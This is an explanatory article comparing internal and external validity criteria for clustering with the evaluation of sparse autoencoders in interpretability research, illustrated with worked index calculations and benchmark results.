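# Internal and External Validity Criteria for Judging Interpretability Methods

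## Judging a result when no one knows the right answer

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Some interpretability methods, called unsupervised, search those numbers for patterns without a list of what the patterns should be. This is useful because they may find something nobody expected, but it also means there is no answer key for checking the result.

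Researchers in cluster analysis, the study of methods for sorting objects into groups, have faced the same difficulty for decades and have developed many scores to address it. Internal criteria judge a grouping from the data alone, while external criteria compare it with outside information. The same division applies to interpretability methods, where it matters in practice because people hope to use these methods to check AI systems for harmful or hidden behaviour.

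### Clustering

Clustering aims to divide a set of points into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the members of other groups. Each point represents an object, such as a customer, a document or an animal, and its coordinates are measurements of that object. This aim doesn't specify what counts as resemblance or how many groups there should be. In *Data Clustering*, a survey of fifty years of the field, Jain (2009) calls a cluster "a subjective entity that is in the eye of the beholder".

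The most familiar algorithm, k-means, dates from 1955. The user picks a number of groups, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the points. It then repeats two steps: it assigns every point to the nearest centre, and it moves every centre to the mean of its points. It stops when no point changes group. Each round lowers the squared error

J = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

where the sum runs over all points x, and μ(x) is the centre of the group that contains x. Different starting centres can lead to different final groups. The error J also shrinks as K grows, and it reaches zero when every point has a group to itself, so the grouping with the lowest error is a useless one unless something else limits the number of groups.

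### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the activation that researchers usually study has 2,304 numbers. Somewhere in these numbers, the network represents properties of the text, called features, such as that a passage is legal prose or a DNA sequence.

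A single number in an activation vector often does not stand for a single feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, a fixed pattern across the whole vector. On this view, the activation is the sum of the directions of the few features present at that moment.

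A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this addition. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation x into a much longer vector h:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

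x̂ = Vh + c

Every latent has one column of V, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation x̂. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training then looks for the values of W, b, V and c that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over millions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sum of all the latents' values, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. If λ is low, so many latents are active at once that a reader can do little with the result. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

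In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation. They set the average number of latents active on one token (the L0) at levels between 80 and 320. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and names it. The loss does not measure meaning. Korznikov and colleagues describe the idea that a low loss yields latents matching the network's real features as a premise of the method, so it needs to be tested.

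### An answer whether or not there is structure

K-means and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are closely related. In k-means, the cluster centres form a dictionary, and exactly one entry represents each point. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), a paper on explaining image models, therefore treats k-means as an extremely sparse form of dictionary learning, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a general autoencoder formula that covers it. An SAE allows a few dozen or a few hundred entries per point instead of one. Both techniques also have a trivial solution, which in k-means is to give every point its own group. For SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests, that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could in theory reconstruct every activation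 perfectly and explain nothing.

Both techniques also return a result even when there is nothing to find. Jain shows this for clustering with points scattered uniformly over a square, which by construction contain no groups. When k-means is set to find three clusters, it still divides the square into three.

The nearest equivalent for SAEs is an experiment by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models of several sizes with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the activations of these random networks. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and used it to judge which tokens activated that latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions worked about as well for the random network as for the trained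 one. In the smallest models, the trained network had a clearer advantage.

This case is less clear-cut than the square, because the random networks were still given ordinary text. Heap and colleagues suggest, but do not establish, that text has a sparse structure which a random network largely preserves. The latents may therefore have tracked structure in the text rather than anything the network had learned. A control run removed the text's structure too, by feeding the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token. Training still produced an SAE full of latents, but their descriptions did little better than chance.

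*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always appear together in the data, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. There may also be several right answers. Jain reports an example in which sixteen animals, described by thirteen yes-or-no properties, could be soundly grouped in two ways. They fell into mammals and birds when the analysts gave more weight to appearance, and into predators and non-predators when they gave more weight to activity.

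### Internal, external and relative criteria

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a company's language model has a hidden behavior, such as giving worse advice to one group of users. The auditor has two SAEs for the model but only has time to work with one. SAE A reconstructs the activations more accurately at the same L0. SAE B's latents better match a list of concepts people labelled in advance. Such choices are common. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on just two language models.

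Cluster analysis has names for the scores the auditor might rely on. The usual source for these names is a 1988 textbook by Anil Jain and Richard Dubes, and Jain has since restated their scheme.

An internal criterion measures how well a result fits the data, using the data alone. One example is the silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For SAEs, reconstruction loss and L0 are internal criteria. Such scores need no labels, and an algorithm can optimise them directly. But *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) points out that a user can improve the score without knowing how far it is from the best possible value, or whether the correct structure has been found, if there is one. Aggarwal's textbook chapter *Cluster Analysis* adds that these measures tend to favour particular algorithms, and that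 many of them rise simply because the data is divided into more clusters. For the auditor, SAE A's advantage therefore shows only that A is better at what both SAEs were trained to do.

External criteria compare a result with information the method never saw, which in clustering is normally a set of true class labels. Jain asks, "if the true labels are available, why even bother with clustering?" Labels on a test dataset help researchers choose a method, which they then apply to data without labels. In doing so, they assume that a method that succeeds on the labeled data will also succeed on the unlabeled data.

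A relative criterion compares several results, such as k-means groupings with different values of K, and picks the best. The auditor's problem has this form, since the auditor only needs to know which of the two SAEs to open, not how good either is in absolute terms. But ranking them requires a score, so the auditor still has to choose between internal and external information.

### Matching labels and helping someone

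External criteria take two forms that are easy to confuse. A label-based criterion measures how well the result agrees with concepts that someone has labelled or, with artificial data, with the features that its makers put there. A task-based criterion measures how much the method improves performance on a task that someone wants done, compared with a baseline that lacks the method. Fränti lists performance in an application as a separate approach, alongside internal and external validation. Both forms count as external here because they use information from outside the data, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

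A grouping of the sixteen animals into mammals and birds can agree perfectly with a zoologist's labels and still be useless to a keeper who must decide which animals can safely share an enclosure. The auditor may be in the same position, because SAE B's latents match a list of concepts that somebody thought of beforehand, and a hidden habit is unlikely to be on that list. If a concept is on the list, the auditor could use its labels to train a simple classifier on the activations without an SAE, which is why a task-based criterion needs the baseline. In Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, other methods did better than SAEs on several of the tasks, which a ranking of SAEs alone would not show.

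Clustering researchers disagree about how much a method's usefulness in an application should count when judging it. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that clustering should always be studied in the context of its end use, and that the search for an algorithm that is best in every domain is futile. Fränti is more sceptical of application scores, because clustering is only one component of a larger system and rarely the critical one. In his example, speaker recognition, avoiding the poorest algorithm and the smallest model size was enough, and the choice beyond that hardly affected accuracy. His objection is a good one for someone trying to build better clustering algorithms, who learns little from a score that barely changes. It is weaker for the auditor, who would benefit from knowing that both SAEs help equally, or that neither helps, before spending a week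 on one of them.

### The other meaning of internal and external validity

In experimental research, the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" mean something different. A study has internal validity if the effect it reports is causal, and external validity if the effect also holds in other settings. This framework goes back to work by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley in 1963, and *Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* applies a later version of it to predictive models.

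Reviews of machine-learning benchmarks follow this usage somewhat loosely. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) drew on 107 survey papers to classify how evaluations fail. They count weak baselines and overused test sets as failures of internal validity. Under external validity, they ask whether progress on one benchmark carries over to other problems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise treats false labels in a benchmark as an internal problem and a poor match with real-world performance as an external one.

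In the clustering sense, "internal" and "external" describe where the information behind a score comes from, while in the experimental sense they describe how far to trust a finding. A single study can involve both senses. For example, a trial might compare auditors who work with SAE B to auditors who work without it. The difference in their success, called the uplift, is an external criterion because it depends on a task outside the data. In the experimental sense, the trial would lack internal validity if the auditors with the SAE were also more experienced, and external validity if the benefit appeared in one small model but vanished in larger ones. For the scores discussed here, "internal criterion" and "external criterion" have the clustering sense.

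A trial like that is the most direct way to settle the auditor's choice, but it is expensive because it needs skilled people and a model whose hidden behaviour the organisers already know. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues required every test in their benchmark to finish within an hour or two per SAE. So researchers use a quick score as a substitute for the outcome they care about. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, call such a substitute a proxy outcome and warn that it may measure the wrong thing altogether. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome that matters. The auditor has a reconstruction loss, an L0 and a label-based score for each SAE, and needs to know which of them, alone or together, should guide the choice.

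## How clustering indices score a grouping

An SAE is too large to check by hand, so this example uses the four points (0,0), (0,1), (10,0) and (10,1), the corners of a rectangle ten units wide and one unit high. Labelling them by their second coordinate gives the labelled grouping, which puts the two bottom corners in one group and the two top corners in the other. The left–right grouping instead pairs each point with its close neighbour. The k-means error J is 1 for the left–right grouping and 100 for the labelled one, so an algorithm that minimises J without seeing the labels should choose the left–right grouping.

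### Internal indices

The silhouette starts from two averages for each point i. The first, a(i), is its average distance to the other points in its own group. The second, b(i), is its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

which lies between −1 and 1. In the left–right grouping, the point (0,0) is 1 away from its partner. The points of the other group are 10 and about 10.05 away, so b is about 10.02 and the silhouette is 9.02/10.02, or about 0.90. In the labelled grouping, its partner is 10 away, while the other group's points are 1 and 10.05 away. That makes b about 5.52 and the silhouette about −0.45. A negative value means that the point is closer, on average, to another group than to its own. The rectangle is symmetrical, so all four points get the same value, and so does the grouping as a whole.

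In real data, points have different scores, so the user has to average them. Users usually take a plain mean over all points, which gives larger groups more weight. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) warns that unequal group sizes can distort the result. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, take the mean within each group first and then average across groups, so that all groups count equally.

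The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them:

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (n − K)]

Here n is the number of points, K is the number of groups and W is the k-means error J. B is the sum of the squared distances from the group centres to the mean of all the data, counting each centre once for every point in its group. For the left–right grouping, B is 100 and W is 1, so the index is 200. For the labelled grouping, B is 1 and W is 100, so the index is 0.02.

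Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) observe in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* that k-means and the Calinski–Harabasz index use the same squared Euclidean distance. B and W also always add up to the same total for a given dataset, so at a fixed K the index ranks groupings in exactly the same order as J. A high score for a k-means result is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond k-means having found a low value of J. The index adds information beyond J only when the user compares different values of K.

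The Davies–Bouldin index looks, for each group, at the other group that is hardest to tell apart from it:

DB = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Sᵢ is the average distance of group i's points from their centre cᵢ, and d is the distance between two centres. A lower score is better. The left–right grouping scores 0.1 and the labelled grouping scores 10. The index remains popular, but Fränti advises against it because he finds it unstable and often inaccurate.

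The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between points in different groups by the largest distance between points in the same group. The left–right grouping scores 10/1 = 10 and the labelled grouping scores 1/10 = 0.1. Because the index depends on only two distances, a single stray point can give an otherwise good grouping a low score.

All four indices give their best scores to tight, well-separated, roughly round groups. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) lists a bias towards convex clusters as a drawback of the first three. A cluster is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The survey also notes that Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin need coordinates in Euclidean space, while the silhouette can work with other distance measures.

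### Groups with irregular shapes

Indices that favour round groups give poor scores to two rings with the same centre. Chicco, Sabino and colleagues (2025), in *The DBCV index is more informative than DCSI, CDbw, and VIASCKDE indices*, built such a dataset from an inner ring of radius 0.5 and an outer ring of radius 1.5. The two groups are obvious in a plot, but their centres coincide, so B and the denominator in the Davies–Bouldin formula are both close to zero. A point on the outer ring is, on average, about 1.9 away from the rest of its own ring but only about 1.5 from the inner ring, so its silhouette is negative.

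Moulavi, Jaskowiak and colleagues (2014) proposed a different index in *Density-based clustering validation*, known as DBCV. It treats a cluster as a dense region with sparser space around it, whatever its shape. The calculation has several steps. Each point first gets a core distance, which is small where the group is dense:

core(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) Σⱼ (1/dⱼ)^D ]^(−1/D)

Here m is the size of the group, D is the number of coordinates, and the dⱼ are the distances from x to the other members. The nearest members count most. The reachability distance between two points is the largest of three numbers: their two core distances and the ordinary distance between them. This pushes isolated points further away from everything else.

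Next, the method joins the points of each group into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects them all. The longest internal link in this tree is the group's sparseness. The group's separation is the smallest reachability distance from any of its points to a point in another group. Its score is

V = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness)

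and DBCV is the average of V over the groups, weighted by their size. The formula has the same form as the silhouette, with gaps in place of average distances. A group may be as long and bent as it likes, provided that the widest gap inside it is narrower than the gap to its neighbours. Some algorithms also leave stray points unassigned as noise. These points belong to no group but still count in the total, so, as Piekenbrock and Hahsler explain in the documentation for their *dbcv* software, more noise means a lower score.

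Chicco and colleagues tested DBCV by degrading four artificial shapes in stages, mostly by adding noise, and counting how often each index fell from one stage to the next. DBCV fell in 26 of 36 steps, and the best of three other density-based indices fell in 20. This is modest evidence, because the count ignores how far a score drops. In one dataset, an inner ring moved gradually into an outer one, and DBCV stayed around 0.5 throughout, yet seven of its 26 falls came from that dataset.

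### External indices

The Rand index compares two groupings by going through every pair of points. The groupings agree on a pair if both put the two points together or both keep them apart, and the index is the share of pairs on which they agree. *Characterizing and comparing external measures for the assessment of cluster analysis* (2021) writes it as

R = (N₁₁ + N₀₀) / N

where N₁₁ counts the pairs that both groupings put together, N₀₀ the pairs that both keep apart, and N all pairs. Four points make six pairs. The left–right grouping and the labels put no pair together in common, and they agree only on keeping the two diagonals apart, so R is 2/6, or about 0.33.

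As the number of groups grows, any sensible grouping puts most pairs in different groups, and agreement on these pairs dominates the score. Fränti finds that the Rand index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable result, and it is the only external index he advises against outright. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example in which the Rand index was 0.677 even though the overlaps between the two groupings were random numbers.

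The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

E is the average Rand index over random groupings. The usual definition of "random", described in *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017), keeps the number and sizes of the groups fixed and shuffles the points among them. Identical groupings then score 1 and random ones average 0. The score for the random table from the previous paragraph falls from 0.677 to −0.014.

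There are only three ways to split the four points into two pairs. One matches the labels and has R = 1, and the other two have R = 1/3, so E = 5/9. The left–right grouping therefore scores (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5. This score is so far below zero mostly because the sample is tiny. With a hundred points at each corner instead of one, the same comparison gives about −0.0025. The two groupings are unrelated, since knowing whether a point is on the left doesn't help predict whether it is at the top.

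Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures that relation directly. It asks how much knowing a point's group reduces uncertainty about its label. If a share pᵢ of the points is in group i, the grouping's entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger when there are many groups of similar size. The mutual information between groups and labels is

I = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ qⱼ) )

where qⱼ is the share of points with label j and pᵢⱼ the share with both group i and label j. Several ways of scaling this to lie between 0 and 1 are in use. *Machine learning meets complex networks via coalescent embedding in the hyperbolic space* divides I by the square root of the product of the two entropies. For the left–right grouping, every pᵢⱼ is 1/4, exactly the product of 1/2 and 1/2, so every logarithm is zero and NMI is 0.

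Set-matching indices match each whole group to a label and count the points that the match labels correctly. Fränti calls the match a mapping if several groups may share one label, and a pairing if each label goes to at most one group. Clustering accuracy, the most popular of these indices, uses the pairing that labels the most points correctly. If the numbers of groups and labels differ, it adds empty groups to make them equal. The left–right grouping scores 0.5, since either pairing labels two of the four points correctly.

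Fränti prefers the centroid index, which counts how many cluster centres are in the wrong place. On an artificial dataset with 100 clusters, one algorithm misplaced 18 centres and still had an NMI of 0.96. The count is much easier to interpret than the NMI, but it ignores small errors at the edges of groups, so he recommends clustering accuracy where those errors matter.

### The same points in different units

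Multiplying the second coordinate by 100, as when converting metres to centimetres, doesn't change the objects or their labels. But the points now form a rectangle ten units wide and a hundred high.

| Index | Left–right, original | Labelled, original | Left–right, stretched | Labelled, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.90 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 200 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 200 |
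| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Dunn | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Rand | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Adjusted Rand | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| NMI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clustering accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The internal scores swap exactly, because the new rectangle has the same proportions as the old one turned on its side, and each of these indices is a ratio in which overall size cancels out. If the factor were 10 instead of 100, the points would form a square and both groupings would have a silhouette of about 0.17. (Two points per group are too few for a meaningful estimate of density, so DBCV is not in the table.)

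An internal index therefore scores a grouping relative to a chosen distance. The silhouette of 0.90 is correct both times, but each time it depends on the units someone chose beforehand. The four points alone don't determine which choice was right. That depends on whether a difference in the first coordinate matters more than a difference in the second for the purpose at hand.

The stretch does not change external indices because they are calculated without the coordinates. For the same reason, they don't account for how well a grouping divides up the space. Simpson and colleagues show two groupings of one dataset with the same adjusted Rand index, 0.51, although one visibly does this much worse.

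Wang and Ye study deep clustering, where the distances between points change as a side effect of training. A neural network converts the data into a smaller set of coordinates and then groups the points in that space. Each training run produces its own space, and researchers commonly score each grouping in the space from its own run. Wang and Ye prove that, under their assumptions, comparing scores from two different spaces does not reliably identify the better grouping, even if the index ranks groupings perfectly within each space and however much data there is.

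They also ran one deep clustering method on eight image datasets with up to 42 settings each, and checked how closely the Calinski–Harabasz index's ranking of the results matched their ranking by NMI. The average rank correlation was 0.29 when they scored each grouping in its own space, and 0.77 when they scored every grouping in all the spaces and averaged the scores. With the Davies–Bouldin index, however, averaging lowered the correlation from 0.16 to about zero. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, made little difference to the silhouette's rankings.

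### Preferences in external indices

External indices, like internal ones, are not neutral. Suppose an algorithm returns the trivial solution, with each of the four points in its own group. The adjusted Rand index is 0, which seems fair, but the Rand index is 0.67, twice what the left–right grouping gets, and NMI is 0.71. A one-way mapping from groups to labels gives a perfect score, because every group contains only one label. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* proves that NMI is biased in general, and most clearly when a result has more groups than there are labels.

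These indices also differ in how much weight they give large groups. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that the adjusted Rand index is a weighted average of scores for individual groups, in which the large ones dominate. Fränti suggests the pair-set index for weighting every group equally. It divides the overlap of two matched groups by the size of the larger one. Simpson and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which weighting is right. There may be no general answer, because someone looking for a rare group would want equal weights, while someone sorting a million documents may care only about the total number of mistakes.

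A subtler bias depends on how the labels are distributed. In *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices*, Lei, Bezdek and colleagues (2016) generated random groupings of 100,000 objects, with 2 to 15 groups, and compared them with a random set of labels. Because the groupings were random, a neutral index should have given the same average score for any number of groups. With five labels of equal size, the Rand index rose steadily with the number of groups and was highest at 15. When 80 per cent of the objects had the same label and the rest were spread over the other four, the trend reversed and two groups scored highest.

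A short calculation explains the reversal. Let s be the probability that two randomly chosen objects share a label, which is the sum of the squared label shares. A random grouping into c equal groups puts two objects together with probability 1/c. In a large dataset, the expected Rand index is the probability that groups and labels agree about a pair:

s/c + (1 − s)(1 − 1/c) = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)/c

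As c grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. That term is negative when s is below 1/2, so adding groups raises the score, while adding groups lowers it when s is above 1/2. With five equal labels, s is 0.2 and the expected score rises from 0.50 with two groups to 0.76 with fifteen. With the skewed labels, s is about 0.65 and the expected score drops from 0.50 to 0.37. Lei and colleagues prove the same rule using a measure of entropy. Users can check which case applies by computing s from the labels before running any algorithm.

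Lei and colleagues tested 26 pair-counting indices and found this bias in five, all of which are the Rand index or a direct function of it. Others are biased in the same direction whatever the labels are. For example, the Jaccard index, which ignores pairs that both groupings put in different groups, gave higher scores to groupings with fewer groups.

The adjusted Rand index showed no trend in these tests, but it did in another experiment, where every candidate grouping copied one true group, containing a fifth of the objects, and divided the rest at random. The index favoured more groups with one set of labels and fewer with another. Its correction for chance assumes an entirely random grouping, but these candidates were partly right, as a real algorithm's output usually is. Lei and colleagues caution that real algorithms may not produce the same trends as their random candidates. Still,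 the adjusted index can be biased, and Simpson and colleagues combined the ranks from six external indices to get a reference ranking for their own tests of internal ones.

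## How often internal indices agree with labels, and why they do not

Someone with unlabelled data can only use internal indices, so it helps to know in advance which of them are reliable. To find out, researchers take data whose groups they already know, cluster it in many ways, score each result with an internal index, and compare the scores with the labels. Lei and colleagues describe this comparison as one of the most important uses of external indices. In studies since 1985, the best internal indices have given their top score to the same grouping as the labels about four times in five on easy data, and a little more than half the time on more varied data.

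### From counting groups to ranking groupings

Milligan and Cooper (1985) carried out the classic test in *An Examination of Procedures for Determining the Number of Clusters*. They made artificial datasets with two to five clearly separate groups and clustered them with four hierarchical algorithms. These algorithms start with each point in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups, which yields one grouping for every possible number of groups. Milligan and Cooper then tested 30 rules for deciding when to stop merging and counted how often each gave the true number of groups.

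The groups in Milligan and Cooper's study were so distinct that the algorithms recovered them very well at the right level, yet some of the rules did badly. The Calinski–Harabasz index did best in that study, according to a successor study, *An extensive comparative study of cluster validity indices* (Arbelaitz, Gurrutxaga and colleagues, 2013). The manual for the statistics package Stata also names the Duda–Hart index as one of the best. Milligan and Cooper cautioned that the performance of some rules might depend on the data.

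This test is flawed because a grouping can have the right number of groups and still be wrong. For example, k-means may split one true group and merge two others, leaving the count unchanged. Simpson and colleagues show a dataset with four true groups in which the k-means result for K = 3 is clearly better than the one for K = 4. An index that gives K = 3 its best score has identified the better grouping, but the 1985 test would count this as a failure.

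Arbelaitz and colleagues therefore changed the criterion, counting an internal index as successful if it gave its best score to the candidate most similar to the labels, as measured by an external index. They compared 30 internal indices on 720 artificial datasets and 20 real ones, using three clustering algorithms. To avoid depending on one external index, they repeated the comparison with three: the adjusted Rand index, the Jaccard index and variation of information, a distance related to mutual information.

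On the artificial data, only the silhouette succeeded more than half the time, though the Calinski–Harabasz index and a variant of Davies–Bouldin exceeded 45 per cent. The average success rate over all 30 indices was 50 per cent for datasets with two groups and 25 per cent for those with eight. It was 53 per cent when the groups were well separated and 18 per cent when they overlapped. Adding 10 per cent of random points cut success to about a third.

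The indices ranked differently on the real datasets, where the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz both did worse. The choice of external measure had made little difference on artificial data, but here it mattered a great deal. Average success was 39 per cent with variation of information, 31 per cent with Jaccard and 10 per cent with the adjusted Rand index. The internal scores were the same each time, so this gap comes entirely from differences in which candidate the external measures rated best.

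Counting successes also treats a near miss like a serious error. Vendramin, Campello and Hruschka (2010) had already proposed an alternative in *Relative clustering validity criteria*, which compared 40 criteria on 962,928 groupings of 1,080 datasets. For each dataset, they computed the correlation between the internal and external indices across all candidate groupings. A high correlation means that the internal index finds the best grouping and also separates good groupings from mediocre and poor ones.

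In one dataset that Simpson and colleagues describe, the true grouping scored best on both the silhouette and the Dunn index, so a success count would rate the two indices equal. Across all the candidate groupings, however, the silhouette's correlation with the Jaccard index was 0.77 and Dunn's was 0.04. If the algorithm had failed to produce the true grouping, a user would have chosen one with a Jaccard score close to 0.9 using the silhouette, but below 0.6 using the Dunn index.

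### When a high correlation means little

An index can also correlate well with the labels without measuring how good the groups are. The Ratkowsky–Lance index includes a division by √K, where K is the number of groups, and it tends to fall as K grows, whether or not the groups are good. In one of Simpson and colleagues' datasets, it still had a correlation of 0.93 with the Jaccard index. When a dataset has few true groups, most candidate groupings have too many, and those with more groups are usually worse. Any score that falls as K grows, such as 1/K, will then look accurate.

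To detect this, Simpson and colleagues computed separate correlations for candidates with more groups than the best one and for candidates with fewer. For Ratkowsky–Lance, these correlations averaged 0.89 and −0.26 respectively, but the average over all candidates was only 0.09.

They also capped K at 25 or 1.75 times the true number of groups, whichever was larger, because a long tail of bad groupings would otherwise dominate the correlation. This helps only partly, because a dataset with two true groups still has 23 candidates with too many groups and none with too few. A trace of the problem appears in the results, where the average correlation for Ratkowsky–Lance was 0.33 on datasets with ten or fewer groups and −0.44 on datasets with more.

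The Calinski–Harabasz index had the opposite problem in the 2010 study, where it was among the best at finding the number of groups but did poorly on most correlation tests. Vendramin and colleagues had used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. Simpson and colleagues found that Calinski–Harabasz often rises along a steep curve as groupings improve, which lowers its Pearson correlation even though it ranks the groupings in the right order. With Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, the index was among the best on both tests.

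### The 2025 benchmark

The largest of these comparisons, by Simpson and colleagues, covers 26 internal indices, eight algorithms and 16,177 new artificial datasets with 2 to 50 groups and 2 to 200 coordinates. Some datasets have overlapping groups, groups of unequal size or background noise. The study also reuses 972 of the 2010 datasets, whose groups are compact and well separated. For each dataset and algorithm, the researchers ranked the candidate groupings by their combined standing on six external indices, then compared this reference ranking with each internal index's ranking.

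| Index | Best grouping found, 2010 data | Best grouping found, new data | Mean rank correlation, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 79.6% | 57.2% | 0.69 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 |
| DBCV | 79.6% | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 54.0% | 47.6% | 0.32 |
| Dunn | 63.2% | 39.7% | 0.10 |
| Ratkowsky–Lance | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0.09 |

Most algorithms produced at least 24 candidates per dataset, so a random choice would have found the best one at most about 4 per cent of the time. By that standard, 57 per cent is a good result. But Simpson and colleagues left out about 11.5 per cent of the cases, in which no candidate had an adjusted Rand index of at least 0.6. They reasoned that it is unfair to judge an index by how it ranks candidates that are all bad. This makes sense for comparing indices, but a user with unlabelled data can't tell whether any of the candidates is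 good. The indices are therefore probably less reliable in practice than the table suggests.

The choice of algorithm affected the results more than the properties of the data did. The next table gives the mean rank correlation for each algorithm. Single, average, complete and Ward linkage are hierarchical methods that differ in how they measure the distance between two groups. HDBSCAN\* groups points in dense regions and leaves stray points unassigned.

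| Algorithm | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | DBCV | Davies–Bouldin | Dunn | Best of all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.03 | Silhouette |
| Single linkage | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.12 | CDbw (0.88) |
| Average linkage | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.13 | CDbw (0.82) |
| Complete linkage | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | CDbw (0.76) |
| Ward linkage | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.01 | Silhouette |
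| Gaussian mixture | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.03 | Point-biserial (0.61) |
| Spectral | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.23 | −0.02 | WB (0.80) |
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | Silhouette |

CDbw combines density with the distances between groups. The point-biserial index correlates the distance between two points with whether they are in different groups. WB uses the same two sums of squares as Calinski–Harabasz.

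The silhouette is the most consistent of these indices, though it is the best for only three algorithms. Calinski–Harabasz has its lowest correlation on k-means, which uses the same measure of distance. Arbelaitz and colleagues found it the best index for k-means, but they counted only how often it identified the top candidate. Almost every index does well on HDBSCAN\*, even Dunn. This may be partly because Simpson and colleagues lowered every internal score in proportion to the share of points left unassigned. If groupings with many unassigned points also match the labels poorly, this adjustment alone would produce some agreement.

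Overlap between groups reduced agreement with the labels more than any other property of the data. It lowered the silhouette's mean correlation from 0.69 to 0.53, and WB was the best index for overlapping groups. WB was also best for datasets with more than ten groups or more than 25 coordinates, while the silhouette was best for those with fewer. With noise, the silhouette stayed first, DBCV rose from sixth to second, and Calinski–Harabasz dropped from third to seventh. The point-biserial index was first for compact groups and seventh for loose ones.

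Users can apply the results for algorithms directly, since they know which algorithm they ran. The results for types of data are harder to use, because someone with unlabelled data doesn't know how much the groups overlap or how many there really are.

### Groupings that labels cannot rank

In a second test, all the candidate groupings for a dataset had the same number of groups, K, so drift with K no longer helped or hurt an index. As a result, Ratkowsky–Lance rose from 24th place to fourth by mean correlation. The point-biserial index came first. The silhouette found the best grouping in 56 per cent of cases when K was correct, but in only 34 per cent when K was 30 per cent too low and 39 per cent when it was 30 per cent too high.

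Simpson and colleagues ran a third test, which used neither clustering algorithms nor external indices. They started with the true groups and made them worse in steps, either by merging the most similar pairs or by splitting the largest groups, so the order of quality was known by construction. The true grouping scored best on the Calinski–Harabasz index in 90 per cent of the merging series and 98 per cent of the splitting series, and on the silhouette in 75 and 91 per cent respectively.

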